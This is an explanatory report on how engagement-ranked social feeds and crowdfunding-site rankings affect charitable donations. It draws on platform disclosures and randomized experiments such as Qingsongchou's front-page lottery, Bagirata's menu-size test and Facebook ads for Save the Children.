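# How Engagement-Ranked Feeds Shape Charitable Giving, and Whether the Result Matches Donors' Values

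## How does a ranked feed come between a donor and a cause?

Much online fundraising now reaches donors through ranked lists. When a person opens Facebook, a crowdfunding site or an employer's giving page, software called a recommender selects and orders a few items from a very large stock of posts, videos, fundraisers or other content. Many recommenders rely on engagement, which means the recorded reactions to an item, including clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and shares. Engagement ranking orders items by the reactions they have already received or are predicted to receive.

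Some of those items ask for money, such as a charity's video, a neighbour's post about a sponsored run, or a link to a campaign, which is one fundraising page for a person, project or charity. People were choosing which appeals the public saw long before software existed. Rogelberg (2026), in *GoFundMe CEO sees ‘new era of desperation’ after 40% spike*, describes the drive that the publisher Joseph Pulitzer launched in 1885 for the pedestal of the Statue of Liberty, in which more than 160,000 donors gave $100,000 in about five months. Pulitzer picked one appeal and put it to everybody, whereas a recommender makes a new selection for each viewer at each visit. Nobody at the company has to have evaluated the appeal before the recommender shows it.

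Ranking appeals by other people's reactions may serve donors well, since no one can read through millions of campaigns and those reactions help show which ones deserve a look. But people react to what is vivid at a glance, and their considered preferences (the choices they would stand by after informed comparison and time to think) may be different. Ranking moves money away from what donors value only if three conditions hold. An appeal's position in the feed must change how much it raises. The reactions that lift an appeal must be a poor guide to what donors would endorse. And the money must come at the expense of something the donor values more, because an appeal that only prompts extra giving takes nothing from other causes.

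### How much giving is involved

GoFundMe, a for-profit crowdfunding company founded in 2010, is the best-documented case, though the figures are its own and cover different periods. GoFundMe (2025), a release dated 9 December, reports more than 47 million donations to individuals' fundraisers and 32 million to nonprofits in 2025. Users also shared fundraisers more than 72 million times, or about nine shares for every ten donations.

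A later count covers nonprofits alone. *The Kindness Gap* (Kindler, 2026) reports that 8.6 million donors made more than 34 million donations, worth $2.7 billion, between July 2025 and June 2026. That is roughly $79 a gift and four gifts per donor. The two counts overlap by about half a year, so adding them would count many gifts twice.

GoFundMe had raised $30 billion since 2010, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *GoFundMe says $30 billion has been raised* (2024), and the company put the total above $40 billion by December 2025. GoFundMe's undated *Press Newsroom* page reports more than $50 million raised a week "to support people like you". That is about $2.6 billion a year, slightly less than nonprofits alone received in the year to June 2026, so the weekly figure is either a conservative minimum or a count of individuals' campaigns only. GoFundMe's *Transparency Center* reports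 an average of about 11.6 million monthly active users in the European Union over a six-month period.

Requests for help with basics are rising quickly. In November 2026 Rogelberg reported company figures for the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Ireland. The number of food-related fundraisers had risen 35% in a year, and the money given to them had risen 50%, so the average food fundraiser took in about 11% more than a year earlier. The figures do not show how the money was distributed among campaigns, however, so the typical campaign may have raised no more than before.

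Social media is a main route to charitable giving, and many new donors first encounter a cause in a feed. Kindler found that every unpaid social channel GoFundMe measured brought more first-time donors to GoFundMe Pro, its fundraising service for nonprofits, than unpaid search, paid search or paid social advertising did. Facebook and Instagram were especially strong. The counts come from a company that sells fundraising software to charities, and they don't show whether the order of posts affected how many donors arrived.

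### From a post to a gift

Suppose a woman opens a campaign to cover her brother's rent and posts the link on Facebook. Meta's document *Facebook Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026, describes what happens next.

Each time one of her friends opens the app, the software gathers every post it could show from the friend's own friends, the groups the friend has joined and the Pages of organisations the friend follows, except those that moderators or filters have flagged. It then looks at signals about each post, such as who wrote it, how the viewer has interacted with that person before, whether it is a photo, a video or a link, and how many of the viewer's friends liked it. A lightweight model uses these signals to narrow the selection to about 500 posts. The rent appeal can be dropped at this point, before anyone has had a chance to see it.

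For the posts that remain, other models predict how the viewer will react. The software combines these predictions into a relevance score, sorts the posts by score and adjusts the order to avoid, for example, showing several videos in a row. In a longer, undated account of the same feed, Meta says it uses over 100 prediction models and thousands of signals. Two of the signals are directly relevant to an appeal of this kind. One is the ratio of clicks, likes and comments to views so far, so the first few friends to see the post influence whether later ones do. The other applies to any post with a link and compares the linked site's popularity on Facebook with its popularity on the internet as a whole.

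Meta groups its most-used models by how well they identify posts that people value. The top group mostly predicts engagement, meaning the chance that the viewer will click on some part of the post, like it, comment, share it or spend time on it, and the number of further comments that would follow. Meta also surveys people on whether a post was "worth your time" and trains a model to predict the answer, but that model is in the next group down. Meta says that no single prediction is a perfect gauge, and that it combines many of them with long-term value in mind. "Engagement ranking" is therefore a fair description of most of the system, but not all of it.

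None of the predictions on Meta's list concerns giving. The closest is how likely a viewer is to follow a link to an outside website and how long the viewer will stay there. Meta presents the list as a selection, so the omission suggests but does not prove that Meta doesn't predict donations. When a post links to a crowdfunding site, though, the donation takes place on another company's page.

So far the appeal has reached only people who already know the woman or belong to the same groups. A separate recommender carries posts to strangers. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, it draws on a portion of Facebook's public posts and predicts, among other things, how long a person will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it, take a screenshot of it, send it privately through another app or click to dismiss it. Facebook inserts these suggestions after scoring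 posts from friends and groups, and adds advertisements last. A campaign whose organiser has few friends with money to spare depends heavily on this recommender.

The viewer then has to notice the post, click and give. Economists use the term limited consideration when people choose among only the few options they have noticed. A feed is a clear example, because a donor cannot weigh the rent appeal against one that never appeared. Viewers can change the order themselves. Facebook lets them hide posts, mark favourites, ask for more or less of a kind of post, or switch to a newest-first list of posts from the accounts they follow.

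Conversion is the share of people reaching a campaign who complete a gift. GoFundMe has tested what affects it by hiding parts of the fundraiser page. Kindler reports that most parts made little difference on their own, except progress towards the goal and recent donation activity. Companies have also tried to reduce the steps needed to donate. ABC News' *GoFundMe bets social media can unlock Gen Z giving* described GoFundMe's 2024 partnership with Meta, which included a donate button on Instagram.

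The number of gifts an appeal receives is the number of people who see it, multiplied by the share who click and the share of those who then give, so it matters which of these steps a recommender predicts. In an invented example, an appeal for an injured dog and one for a hospice have the same average gift and are each shown to 1,000 people. Forty people click on the dog appeal and 5% of them give, making two gifts. Twenty click on the hospice appeal and 15% of them give, making three. A feed that ranks by predicted clicks puts the dog appeal higher. If the higher place triples its audience and the rates stay the same, the dog appeal collects six gifts and the hospice appeal three, although the hospice appeal turned a larger share of its viewers into donors. With different numbers, the feed would favour the appeal that also turns more of its viewers into donors, and Meta's description doesn't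 indicate which case is more common.

### Ranking outside the social feed

Ranking affects giving in four places: unpaid posts, the delivery of paid ads, the discovery and search pages of giving sites, and the suggestions donors see after making a gift.

A charity that buys advertising on Facebook enters an automated auction for each viewer. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* describes a total value score based on the advertiser's bid, the estimated probability that the viewer will take the action the advertiser wants, and the quality of the ad. A lower bid can therefore beat a higher one. The advertiser specifies the action by choosing what Meta's *Bidding* calls an optimisation goal, which can range from clicking a link or watching a video to completing a purchase. An advertiser can therefore target people likely to complete a transaction,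 which is much closer to donating than liking a post is. This targeting requires an advertising budget, which a family behind on its rent is unlikely to have.

Visitors to a giving site usually arrive with some intention to give. Ranking matters least to those who know whom they want to help, because they can search for the organiser's name, the beneficiary's name or the fundraiser's title, as GoFundMe advises. For people who are browsing, GoFundMe recommends filtering fundraisers by purpose, location and whether they are close to their goal. The categories on such a site can affect both who asks for help and who receives it. In October 2020 GoFundMe added a category for rent, food and monthly bills. Martin Lukk, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told Rogelberg that the company was responding to an overwhelming number of such campaigns, and that the new category then seemed to bring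 in still more.

Suggestions made after a gift are based on that gift. Benevity's *Understanding Suggested for You content* explains that the company's workplace giving software identifies the category of the last nonprofit an employee supported, such as education or food security, and looks for similar organisations that the employer's programme allows, preferring those active in the employee's country. An employee who has never given instead sees leading nonprofits from across the platform, ranked by total donations and number of donors. GoFundMe also included "curated recommendations" and discovery tools when it launched Giving Funds, accounts in which people set money aside for charity.

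Benevity's software treats a donor's last gift as a sign of interest, which it often is. But if a donor's first gift was an impulsive one to a food bank whose video was all over their feed that week, the software will fill the next page of suggestions with food charities, whatever the donor would have picked from a wider range.

### What the published rules count

European Union law requires most online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems, and several giving sites publish at least an outline of theirs. The factors used in ranking vary considerably from site to site.

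Every.org, a donation site for nonprofits, uses both donations and engagement to fill its feeds and its emails to donors, giving most weight to how recently people have donated. Likes on a nonprofit or a particular donation also help, as do donors' comments of at least 250 characters. Nonprofits gain by completing or updating their profiles. The site then adjusts the order for each person based on the causes they have supported, their location and the people they follow.

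The crowdfunding site 4fund lets visitors choose how campaigns are sorted. According to its *Content display and searching policy*, they can sort by money received in the last 24 hours (labelled "Popular Today"), most funds, least funds, time remaining, creation date or latest update, and nothing else affects the order of search results. A visitor can therefore see first the campaigns that the "most funds" order puts last. Visitors don't control every list, however. Staff choose the "Extraordinary Fundraisers" on the homepage by their own judgement and without payment, and organisers can buy highlights that put them at the top of the list of promoted fundraisers. When someone wants to donate an item for a campaign to sell, the site lists the best-funded eligible campaigns first. The policy does not specify the default order, which is an important omission if most visitors never change it.

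GoFundMe discloses more about how it ranks fundraisers in its terms of service than in its help pages. In the terms effective from 31 October, GoFundMe (2025) states that it may rank search and browsing results by the visitor's location, contacts the visitor has shared, the category of the fundraiser or a cause that seems to interest the visitor, how near the fundraiser is to its goal, and how recently it has received donations. It gives no weights, and it introduces the list with "such as", so there may be other factors. In its guide to Communities, pages that group fundraisers around a shared cause or event, GoFundMe says only that an algorithm ensures the fundraisers are relevant to the cause. It adds fundraisers to these pages automatically, and an organiser can opt out by withdrawing the fundraiser from search and discovery.

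| List | Engagement | Past donations | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Feed, as described by Meta | Main basis: predicted clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, shares | None listed | Weights; the full set of predictions |
| Every.org feeds and emails | Likes and long comments help | Main basis: how recently people donated | Exact weights |
| 4fund catalogue | None | Last 24 hours or total raised, if the visitor picks those orders | The order before a visitor chooses |
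| GoFundMe search and browsing | None listed | Recency of donations; nearness to goal | Weights; any further factors |
| GoFundMe Communities | Not stated | Not stated | Everything except relevance to the cause |
| Benevity suggestions | None listed | Last nonprofit supported; for new donors, total donations and donor numbers | How it orders close matches |

On paper, then, the giving sites rely much less on engagement than Facebook does. A past donation seems to be better evidence of what people value than a like, because it cost somebody money, but it also depends on which campaigns people were shown. A campaign near the top of the list will tend to get more donations, and a rule that favors recent donations then helps keep it there. GoFundMe's rule may compound the effect, because it uses nearness to the goal and recent donations, the same two features that mattered in its masking experiments.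 If these features make visitors more willing to give, a campaign that has them benefits both from a higher place in the list and from showing them on its own page.

A campaign that went viral on Facebook can carry its advantage over to the giving site in the same way. The burst of recent gifts it received will raise its ranking there, even under a rule that doesn't count likes or shares. The table's distinction between engagement and past donations is therefore less clear in practice than in the rules.

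None of the giving sites' published ranking factors measures how great the need is, what a gift would accomplish, or whether earlier donors were glad they gave. GoFundMe's terms leave that assessment to the donor: "it's up to you to decide if a cause is worth contributing to." The same terms allow the company to run A/B tests, in which different users see different versions of the service, so it could test how changing the order affects donations.

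## How much does a campaign's rank change what it raises?

Campaigns near the top of a list usually raise more than those further down, but position accounts for only part of the gap, because many sites put campaigns at the top when people are already giving to them. Suppose a site ranks campaigns by recent donations. One organiser's friends would give $900 wherever the campaign appeared, while another's would give $150. The site puts the first campaign at the top, where strangers give it another $100. It finishes $850 ahead, but only $100 of that lead comes from its position.

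Researchers can compare campaigns that share recorded traits, such as the same illness and a similar goal, but they can't match campaigns on things nobody recorded, such as how close the organiser's friends are to the patient. Demsyn-Jones (2022), in *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine*, describes the same difficulty at Thumbtack, a site where people hire plumbers, cleaners and other professionals. If an analysis omits an aspect of quality that is correlated with position, the estimated effect of position can include the effect of quality.

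Random placement isolates the effect of rank. When a lottery sets the order, the campaigns in first place are on average no more appealing or better connected than those in tenth, so a consistent difference in what they raise must come from their rank. However, a random order shows people a worse list. Thumbtack decided against shuffling whole pages and instead swapped one pair of neighbouring professionals in each search it tested.

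Hotel bookings illustrate how far a plain comparison can mislead. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 hotel searches on the travel site Expedia, which had randomly assigned shoppers to see either its usual order or a random one. In the random lists, position affected whether people clicked on a hotel but not whether they booked it after clicking. In Expedia's usual lists, position seemed to affect both. Ursu attributes the difference to Expedia placing the hotels people were likely to want at the top. The paper first estimated the average effect of one position at $2.64, which the journal version lowered to $1.92. An earlier estimate, made without random placement, was as high as $35.

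### A lottery for the front page

Qingsongchou, China's largest medical crowdfunding site, runs a lottery of this kind with real appeals. Its policy is to randomly assign when it promotes a campaign and where the campaign ranks. *Fair Ranking Design for Medical Crowdfunding* (Huang, Huang and Zheng, 2026) used this policy to investigate why patients with fewer social connections raise less. Strangers might prefer other campaigns, or they might never notice these patients' campaigns.

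A front-page promotion increased donations by 257%, so a campaign that would otherwise have raised 1,000 yuan would raise 3,570. The effect was concentrated among donors with no connection to the person running the campaign. Friends and relatives presumably hear about the illness directly, so they learn little from seeing the campaign on the front page.

Giving by strangers must therefore grow proportionally much more than the average increase. Suppose, for illustration, that friends gave 800 of the original 1,000 yuan and strangers gave 200, and that promotion doesn't change what friends give. For the total to reach 3,570 yuan, strangers must give 2,770, almost fourteen times what they gave before. The same arithmetic applies to any campaign that raises most of its money from friends. The increase in yuan may still be modest if the campaign was raising very little before promotion.

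The 257% increase is for the promoted campaign, not the whole site, and some of the strangers who gave to it might otherwise have given to the campaign below. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025), on experiments in online marketplaces, explains that items in one list compete for the same users, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated items overstates the effect, especially near the top of the list. Suppose two campaigns would each receive ten gifts, and promoting one draws five gifts away from the other. The promoted campaign now has fifteen gifts and the other has five. A researcher comparing the two would conclude that promotion triples donations, when it raised the promoted campaign's donations by half and left the total at twenty.

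On a site with many campaigns, each unpromoted one loses only a little to those that are promoted, so this error may be small. Even then, total donations might barely change. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) shows mathematically that a change to some listings can shift transactions towards them while hardly affecting the overall number. The Qingsongchou lottery is therefore strong evidence that position influences which campaigns get the money, but much weaker evidence that promotion brings in money that would not otherwise have been given.

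The estimates may still change. The lead author's CV, updated in May, lists the study as a working paper with the status "Reject and Resubmit" at *Marketing Science* (Huang, 2026).

### Noticing a campaign and wanting to give to it

Huang and colleagues estimate that 64% of donors consider at most the top four campaigns, so no more than 36% consider any campaign ranked fifth or lower. Many donors may not consider the fourth either, because the 64% includes those who stop after one, two or three.

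This estimate of limited consideration comes from a model of donors' choices. A low total for the tenth campaign could mean that few people noticed it or that many noticed it and preferred another. Donation records alone can't distinguish between the two, but a structural model (a set of equations describing how people choose, which researchers fit to what people did) can if the campaigns appear in random order.

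Models of this kind usually have two parts. One describes how far down the list donors look. The other describes how a donor chooses among the campaigns they have considered, with giving nothing as a further option. In symbols, if a campaign is in place *r*, the share of visitors who give to it is

*share giving* = Σ (over all *k* ≥ *r*) *s*(*k*) × *p*(*k*)

where *s*(*k*) is the share of visitors who consider exactly the first *k* campaigns, and *p*(*k*) is the chance that such a visitor picks this one. The sum starts at *r* because visitors who stop earlier never consider the campaign at all.

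Random ranking helps separate the effect of attention from the effect of donors' preferences. When the lottery moves a campaign from second place to eighth, the patient, the illness and the story stay the same, so the researchers can attribute the fall in gifts to attention. They can attribute a difference in gifts to donors' preferences if one campaign raises more in second place than another did there. They then find the values of *s* and *p* that best fit the actual donations.

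Suppose there are 1,000 visitors, and 10% of those who consider a campaign give to it. If all of them consider the campaign when it is ranked first, it gets 100 gifts. In fifth place, at most 360 visitors consider it, so it gets at most 36 gifts. That is a drop of at least 64%, even though the people who consider the campaign are just as likely to give.

A site could show a donor every campaign and still leave most of them without serious attention. Thumbtack tracks how far its users scroll, and Demsyn-Jones found that even when users had scrolled past at least ten professionals, their contact rate fell with position faster than the site's measure of quality did.

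### What happens when the order changes

Researchers can use a fitted model to calculate what campaigns would raise under a different ranking. Huang and colleagues simulated two kinds of ranking, including an equality-oriented one that put campaigns with fewer social connections first. It meaningfully reduced inequality in what campaigns raised and only slightly reduced the site's revenue. The small loss makes sense if promotion mainly affects strangers, because a well-connected patient who lost the top place would keep friends' donations, and strangers' attention would go to someone with little other support.

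The other ranking maximised donor surplus, which is how much donors gain from the options they are shown, as estimated from their choices. It significantly increased both revenue and inequality. On this evidence, the site can raise more money while giving donors more of what their choices suggest they want, but the money would be less evenly spread. The estimate does not show whether those choices reflect donors' considered preferences.

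The increase in inequality has two possible sources. Strangers may prefer campaigns that already do well, perhaps because the organisers write better appeals or have more supporters to vouch for them. The ranking rule itself may also add to inequality. Qingsongchou's lottery gives many campaigns a turn near the top, while any rule that keeps the same few there will concentrate attention on them, even if donors like them only slightly better than the rest. If the rule is responsible, a site could undo much of the increase by rotating campaigns that donors like about equally.

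DonorsChoose, where American schoolteachers raise money for classroom supplies, offers a partial comparison because it ranks projects from high-poverty schools higher. Tuck School of Business' *Could Algorithms Create a Win-Win for Both Society and Crowdfunding Platforms?* describes simulations by Prasad Vana and Anja Lambrecht, who had access to the site's ranking code. Removing the preference for poorer schools cut contributions to them by 12.98 percentage points. Doubling it added very little, since ranking can do little more for needy projects once they hold the top places. DonorsChoose also favours projects likely to succeed, because it earns money only when a project reaches its goal. Switching the preference for likely successes on or off did not significantly change the proportion of money going to high-poverty schools. In these simulations, as in the one that favoured poorly connected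 patients in China, helping the worse-off conflicted little with the site's income.

According to *Redesigning VolunteerMatch’s Search Algorithm*, VolunteerMatch, a site that connects volunteers with organisations, originally ranked opportunities to make as many connections as possible, so it kept showing the same few at the top. The researchers and the site then deployed, not just simulated, a new ranking that also considers how many opportunities get at least one volunteer each week. Volunteers give time, which is harder to split among causes than money, but the original ranking had the same problem that the surplus-maximising ranking would create for patients.

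Ursu simulated ranking Expedia's hotels by shoppers' estimated preferences and found that this would almost double the benefit to consumers and raise the site's revenue by as much as 4.59%. At least 40% of the consumers' benefit came from less searching. Donors may also benefit from a good ranking by finding a suitable campaign sooner. The simulation does not cover what happens to the listings at the bottom, which matters far more in medical crowdfunding than in hotel booking.

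All such simulations assume that people would behave under the new order as they did under the old one. But according to Demsyn-Jones, users learn what to expect from a ranking and may browse differently when it changes. Donors who keep finding appeals they don't care for at the top might scroll further, which would weaken the ranking's effect, or they might leave, in which case the equality-oriented order would reduce donations by more than the simulations suggest. A single random promotion is too brief to reveal this learning.

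Organisers may adapt too. If a site openly favoured patients with few connections, some organisers would have a reason to hide a patient's connections or share the appeal less widely. The site could then lose visitors, including friends who arrive to help one patient and go on to help another. A simulation that holds the campaigns and the flow of visitors fixed leaves out this response, so its prediction is most reliable for small changes over short periods.

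### Three, eight or ten people on a screen

If donors consider so few campaigns, a site might do better to show fewer. Hilmy, Lim and Riyanto (2026), in *Screen Set Size and Charitable Giving*, tested this on Bagirata, an Indonesian site where people gave directly to workers who had lost income during the COVID-19 pandemic. Between October 2020 and June 2021, the site randomly assigned each of 2,405 donor sessions to screens of three, eight or the usual ten beneficiaries.

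Each card showed one beneficiary's name and occupation, a short account of their situation, the amount they asked for and how much of it they had received. The software chose the beneficiaries at random from more than 2,000 people whose details Bagirata had checked, and visitors were told that the selection was random. Donors could give to as many people as they liked, or press a button for another random set of the same size.

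| Average per session | 3 cards | 8 cards | 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Amount given | $4.39 | $6.67 | $5.08 |
| Screens viewed | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Cards seen (screens × cards) | about 14 | about 26 | about 26 |

The number of gifts rises as the menu grows from three cards to eight, then falls at ten. Hilmy and colleagues call this pattern an inverted U. They had predicted it, reasoning that donors would struggle to find a good match in a very small menu and tire of comparing options in a large one. After adjusting for the date and the severity of the pandemic, they found that donors with eight cards made 0.185 more gifts per session than donors with ten. The standard error was 0.092, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to about 0.37. The abstract's larger figure of 0.26 comes from a subsample that excludes a lockdown and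 a social media campaign.

The left side of the U is less certain. The experiment did not establish a difference between three cards and eight, and across all sessions three cards did about as well as ten. The researchers also caution that three menu sizes are too few to show a smooth curve or identify the best number of cards for other sites.

The share of sessions that included a gift also did not differ reliably among the three menu sizes, staying between 17% and 19%. The extra gifts with eight cards seem to have come mostly from people who would have given anyway and who gave to more recipients. Total giving did not differ reliably across the full sample, although in the subsample donors with eight cards gave $3.70 more than those with ten. According to the researchers, the total was steadier because many people arrive with a rough sum in mind, and the menu affects how they divide it.

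Records of donors' activity on the site explain the results for the three-card menu better than those for the ten-card menu. Donors with three cards asked for a new draw 1.85 more times than donors with ten, yet saw about 13 fewer people. In sessions that ended in a gift, they also spent 55 seconds longer on each person. Donors with eight cards and donors with ten did not differ reliably in how many people they saw or, in sessions with a gift, in how long they spent on each. It is therefore plausible that two more cards overload a donor, but the evidence is thin.

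Bagirata also lets us measure the effect of position directly, because the order of cards within a screen was random. People in the middle of a screen received a gift about 1.8% of the times their card appeared. A place at the top raised that chance by 0.70 percentage points, or about 39%, and a place at the bottom raised it by 0.48 points. Being a breadwinner with a dependent child raised the chance by about 0.7 points, roughly the same as a place at the top.

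That 39% isn't directly comparable with Qingsongchou's 257%. The 257% is the effect of a front-page promotion on the money a campaign raised, while the 39% is the effect of a few places in the order on the chance of a gift from someone who already had the card in their menu. Bagirata's visitors also knew the order was random, so they had no reason to read a high place as a recommendation. On a site that sorts campaigns by merit or popularity, people may trust the order as well as look first at the top.

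Donors on Bagirata were also more likely to give to people who had already received part of what they asked for. This resembles the advantage that GoFundMe's published rules give to fundraisers close to their goal. The cause is unclear, though, because the software chose the cards at random but the earlier gifts weren't random. An appeal that moved the first donors would probably have moved later ones too, whether or not they could see the progress figure.

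### From giving sites to social feeds

Position mattered in some way for hotels, hired professionals, medical appeals and laid-off workers, so it very likely matters in a social feed too, but how much is far harder to infer. Visitors to Bagirata had clicked a button saying they wanted to distribute money, but more than four in five sessions ended without a gift. Someone scrolling through Facebook has expressed no such wish, and an appeal there competes with holiday photographs and football clips as well as with other appeals. Moving an appeal up the feed may bring many more views but few extra gifts.

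If rank affects whether people look but not what they do afterwards, as in the Expedia result, a higher rank increases an appeal's audience without making anyone more generous. The extra viewers in a feed could well be less interested than the first ones, because the recommender has already shown the appeal to the people most likely to react. In that case gifts would grow more slowly than views.

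The finding about strangers applies only partly to Facebook. It fits posts that Facebook recommends to people outside the organiser's circle, who depend on the software to learn about the campaign. On Qingsongchou, friends' giving depended little on promotion, probably because they had other ways of finding the campaign. On Facebook, the feed may be how a friend learns that someone is ill. An organiser whose post ranks low could therefore lose gifts from acquaintances who would have helped, and an experiment on a giving site's front page would not detect that loss.

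On Facebook, early reactions to a post affect its later rank, whereas a campaign that does well after a lottery puts it first is no more likely to be first next time. The full effect of rank in a feed could therefore be larger than a one-off random promotion would suggest, even if each extra view raises less money.

None of these experiments tested how moving fundraising posts up or down a social feed changes donations. Meta could test this by moving a small random share of such posts and recording gifts made through its own donate button. For posts that link to a crowdfunding site, it would also need that site's donation records.

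## Do the clicks and shares that feeds reward predict donations?

Consider an invented example in which three appeals compete for one slot in a feed, and 1,000 people will see whichever appeal fills it.

| Appeal | Viewers who react | Viewers who give | Average gift | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog rescue | 120 (12%) | 4 (0.4%) | $15 | $60 |
| Neighbour's surgery | 50 (5%) | 6 (0.6%) | $40 | $240 |
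| Malaria charity | 20 (2%) | 3 (0.3%) | $50 | $150 |

Suppose also that most viewers who compare all three prefer the malaria charity. A recommender would then show the dog if it ranked by engagement, the surgery if it ranked by money raised, and the malaria charity if it could rank by considered preferences.

Ranking appeals by reactions would give the same order as ranking them by money raised if every reaction brought in about the same amount. Here the dog rescue raises $0.50 per reaction, the surgery $4.80 and the malaria charity $7.50. The dog rescue gets 2.4 times as many reactions as the surgery, but the surgery raises 9.6 times as much per reaction, so it raises four times as much in total. Two dog rescues that ask for similar sums probably raise similar amounts per reaction, so likes may rank them correctly. Likes are less likely to rank a dog rescue and a surgery correctly because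 the two appeals are much less alike.

Donations would match donors' considered preferences if people gave most to the causes they would choose after comparing them. In the example they don't, perhaps because a viewer who sees only the surgery appeal has nothing to compare it with. A vivid appeal could still draw the most reactions, raise the most money, and serve the cause donors would choose after comparing. How often different appeals lead on these three measures in practice depends first on how closely reactions track donations, and few studies have recorded both.

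### Counting every gift to one charity

Adena and Hager (2024), in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, tested Facebook video ads for Save the Children by comparing total donations from German postal codes that did and did not receive the ads. Most studies of online fundraising track clicks instead. This method can miss a gift from someone who watches a video in November and sends a bank transfer at Christmas. It can also lead researchers to attribute a gift to the ad when the donor clicked but would have given by post anyway.

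Adena and Hager started with Germany's 8,181 postal codes and dropped those where Facebook could reach the fewest or the most people, which left 7,686. They sorted these by how much they expected each to donate and divided the list into groups of six. In each group they randomly picked four postal codes to receive ads and two to receive none. The ads ran for 14 days from 10 November 2017, and the researchers counted gifts until the end of December.

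The researchers also varied the video and how the ads were distributed. Some areas got a video meant to arouse empathy for people in need, and others got one that stressed the charity's competence and effectiveness. In half of the advertised areas, Facebook decided how to spread the ads among postal codes. In the other half, the researchers gave each postal code a fixed budget in proportion to its Facebook reach and expected donations.

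Facebook showed the videos about 2.25 million times to 1.9 million people. Users clicked on a video 16,200 times and on the button leading to the charity's website about 1,500 times. Over the whole period, Save the Children received €129.30 per million inhabitants per day in the areas without ads and €17.65 more in the advertised areas, an increase of about 14%. The number of gifts rose by about 12%, and the evidence for this increase is stronger than for the increase in money.

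Each euro spent on the campaign brought in an estimated €1.45, with a 90% confidence interval of €0.15 to €2.74, so the campaign may have lost money. Adena and Hager raise the estimate to €2.53 by assuming that donors return in later years at typical rates, but the interval is still as wide relative to the estimate.

Their estimates imply roughly 570 extra gifts, about 240 while the ads were running and the rest after the campaign ended. If all 570 had come through the button, more than a third of the people who pressed it would have had to give, which seems too high for an untargeted ad. Many of the extra donors probably reached the charity some other way. The system for tracing gifts from the button failed, so nobody can check this directly.

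The table compares the two videos and the two ways of allocating the ads. Gifts and sums are increases over the areas without ads, per million inhabitants per day.

| | Empathy video | Effectiveness video | Facebook allocates | Fixed budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video clicks per million views | 7,182 | 6,636 | 7,444 | 6,365 |
| Extra gifts, first 14 days | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Extra gifts, to end of year | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
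| Extra money, first 14 days | €27.50 | €3.96 | €22.75 | €8.69 |
| Extra money, to end of year | €14.58 | €20.73 | €18.59 | €16.71 |

The empathy video got 8% more clicks than the effectiveness video, and people watched it for longer. It also seemed to bring in far more money during the campaign, but by the end of the year the effectiveness video had raised slightly more. None of these differences in giving, including the large early one, is statistically reliable.

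The journal version, Adena and Hager (2025), concludes that click data "may be an inappropriate proxy for donations". That is sound advice for a charity judging its ads, because anyone who stopped counting after two weeks would have chosen the empathy video on evidence that did not last. But the experiment doesn't show that clicks predict donations badly, because the difference in clicks between the two videos was too small to distinguish a perfect proxy from a useless one. If the extra money had been exactly proportional to clicks, the videos would have differed by only about €1.40 per million inhabitants per day, while the standard error of each year-end estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, is more than €11.

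The comparison between Facebook's allocation and fixed budgets is more favourable to engagement. Adena and Hager had worried that Facebook would seek out the cheapest viewers, who might live in areas with little to give. Its allocation drew 17% more clicks than the fixed budgets and did at least as well on every measure of giving, though again the differences in giving are not reliable. They think it plausible that Facebook was maximising engagement with the ads, in which case doing so did not harm the charity.

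However, Facebook was deciding where to show a given appeal, not which appeal to show. People who click on a children's charity are probably more interested in children's charities than people who don't, so clicks can help find the right audience. But a charity whose video gets more clicks than another's won't necessarily receive more money. In the invented example, clicks could reliably show which of the 1,000 viewers might help with the surgery, and ranking the appeals by clicks could still put the dog first.

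Some of Save the Children's extra money may have come from other charities. In records Adena and Hager obtained, online gifts to an alliance of 23 charities doing similar work fell by an estimated €25 to €59 per million inhabitants per day over the whole period, depending on the correction for differences between the areas before the campaign. This estimated loss is larger than Save the Children's gain, but the standard errors are about €30. On betterplace.org, Germany's largest donation site, children's projects lost about €41 relative to other projects during the campaign, but by the end of the year the estimate had shrunk to €9 and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These results give some reason to suspect displacement, which clicks on the original ad can't measure, but they don't give a usable estimate of its size.

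### Thirty pledges from 6.4 million people

An earlier Facebook experiment produced much more engagement than giving. In *Viral Altruism?*, Lacetera, Macis and Mele (2014) worked with HelpAttack!, an app that let people pledge money to a charity and pay a small amount toward it each time they posted, for example 20 cents per update up to $20. The app normally announced each pledge to the user's friends. In the summer of 2012, the researchers ran ads and sponsored posts asking people to use the app to support Heifer International, which gives farm animals to poor families.

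The campaign reached about 6.4 million people. Almost 6,000 clicked, 2,008 liked a post, 303 shared one, 213 commented and 30 made a pledge. In the abstract of the published version, Lacetera, Macis and Mele (2016) call these pledges donations, but according to the working paper some users deleted theirs within days. The researchers spent $13.50 on ads for each dollar raised, whereas the German estimate is about €0.69 per euro.

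Part of that gap comes from the app. Donors had to install it, give it access to their profiles and let the company keep 8.25% of their gift. To test whether this mattered, the researchers asked about 1,600 Americans whether they would give $5 out of a hypothetical $10. According to UK Fundraising's *Social media drives response but can fail on donations, says study*, about 35% said yes, and fewer did when the question mentioned an outside processor, a fee or Heifer, which is less well known than the Red Cross. The researchers counted only pledges made through the app, but Heifer told them it had noticed no rise in other donations.

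The gap between Heifer's 2,008 likes and 30 pledges is little evidence about whether likes are a good basis for ranking. If every charity on Facebook received exactly one gift for every 67 likes, roughly Heifer's rate, hardly anyone who liked an appeal would give, but sorting charities by likes would still put them in order of gifts received. Ranking by likes gives the wrong order only if gifts per like vary between appeals, and a study of one charity cannot measure that.

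A low rate of giving can also add up to a lot of money on a site as large as Facebook. GoFundMe counted about 1.3 million donations through Facebook and believes 47% of them were first-time gifts, according to *Study*, an October 2026 news report in The NonProfit Times.

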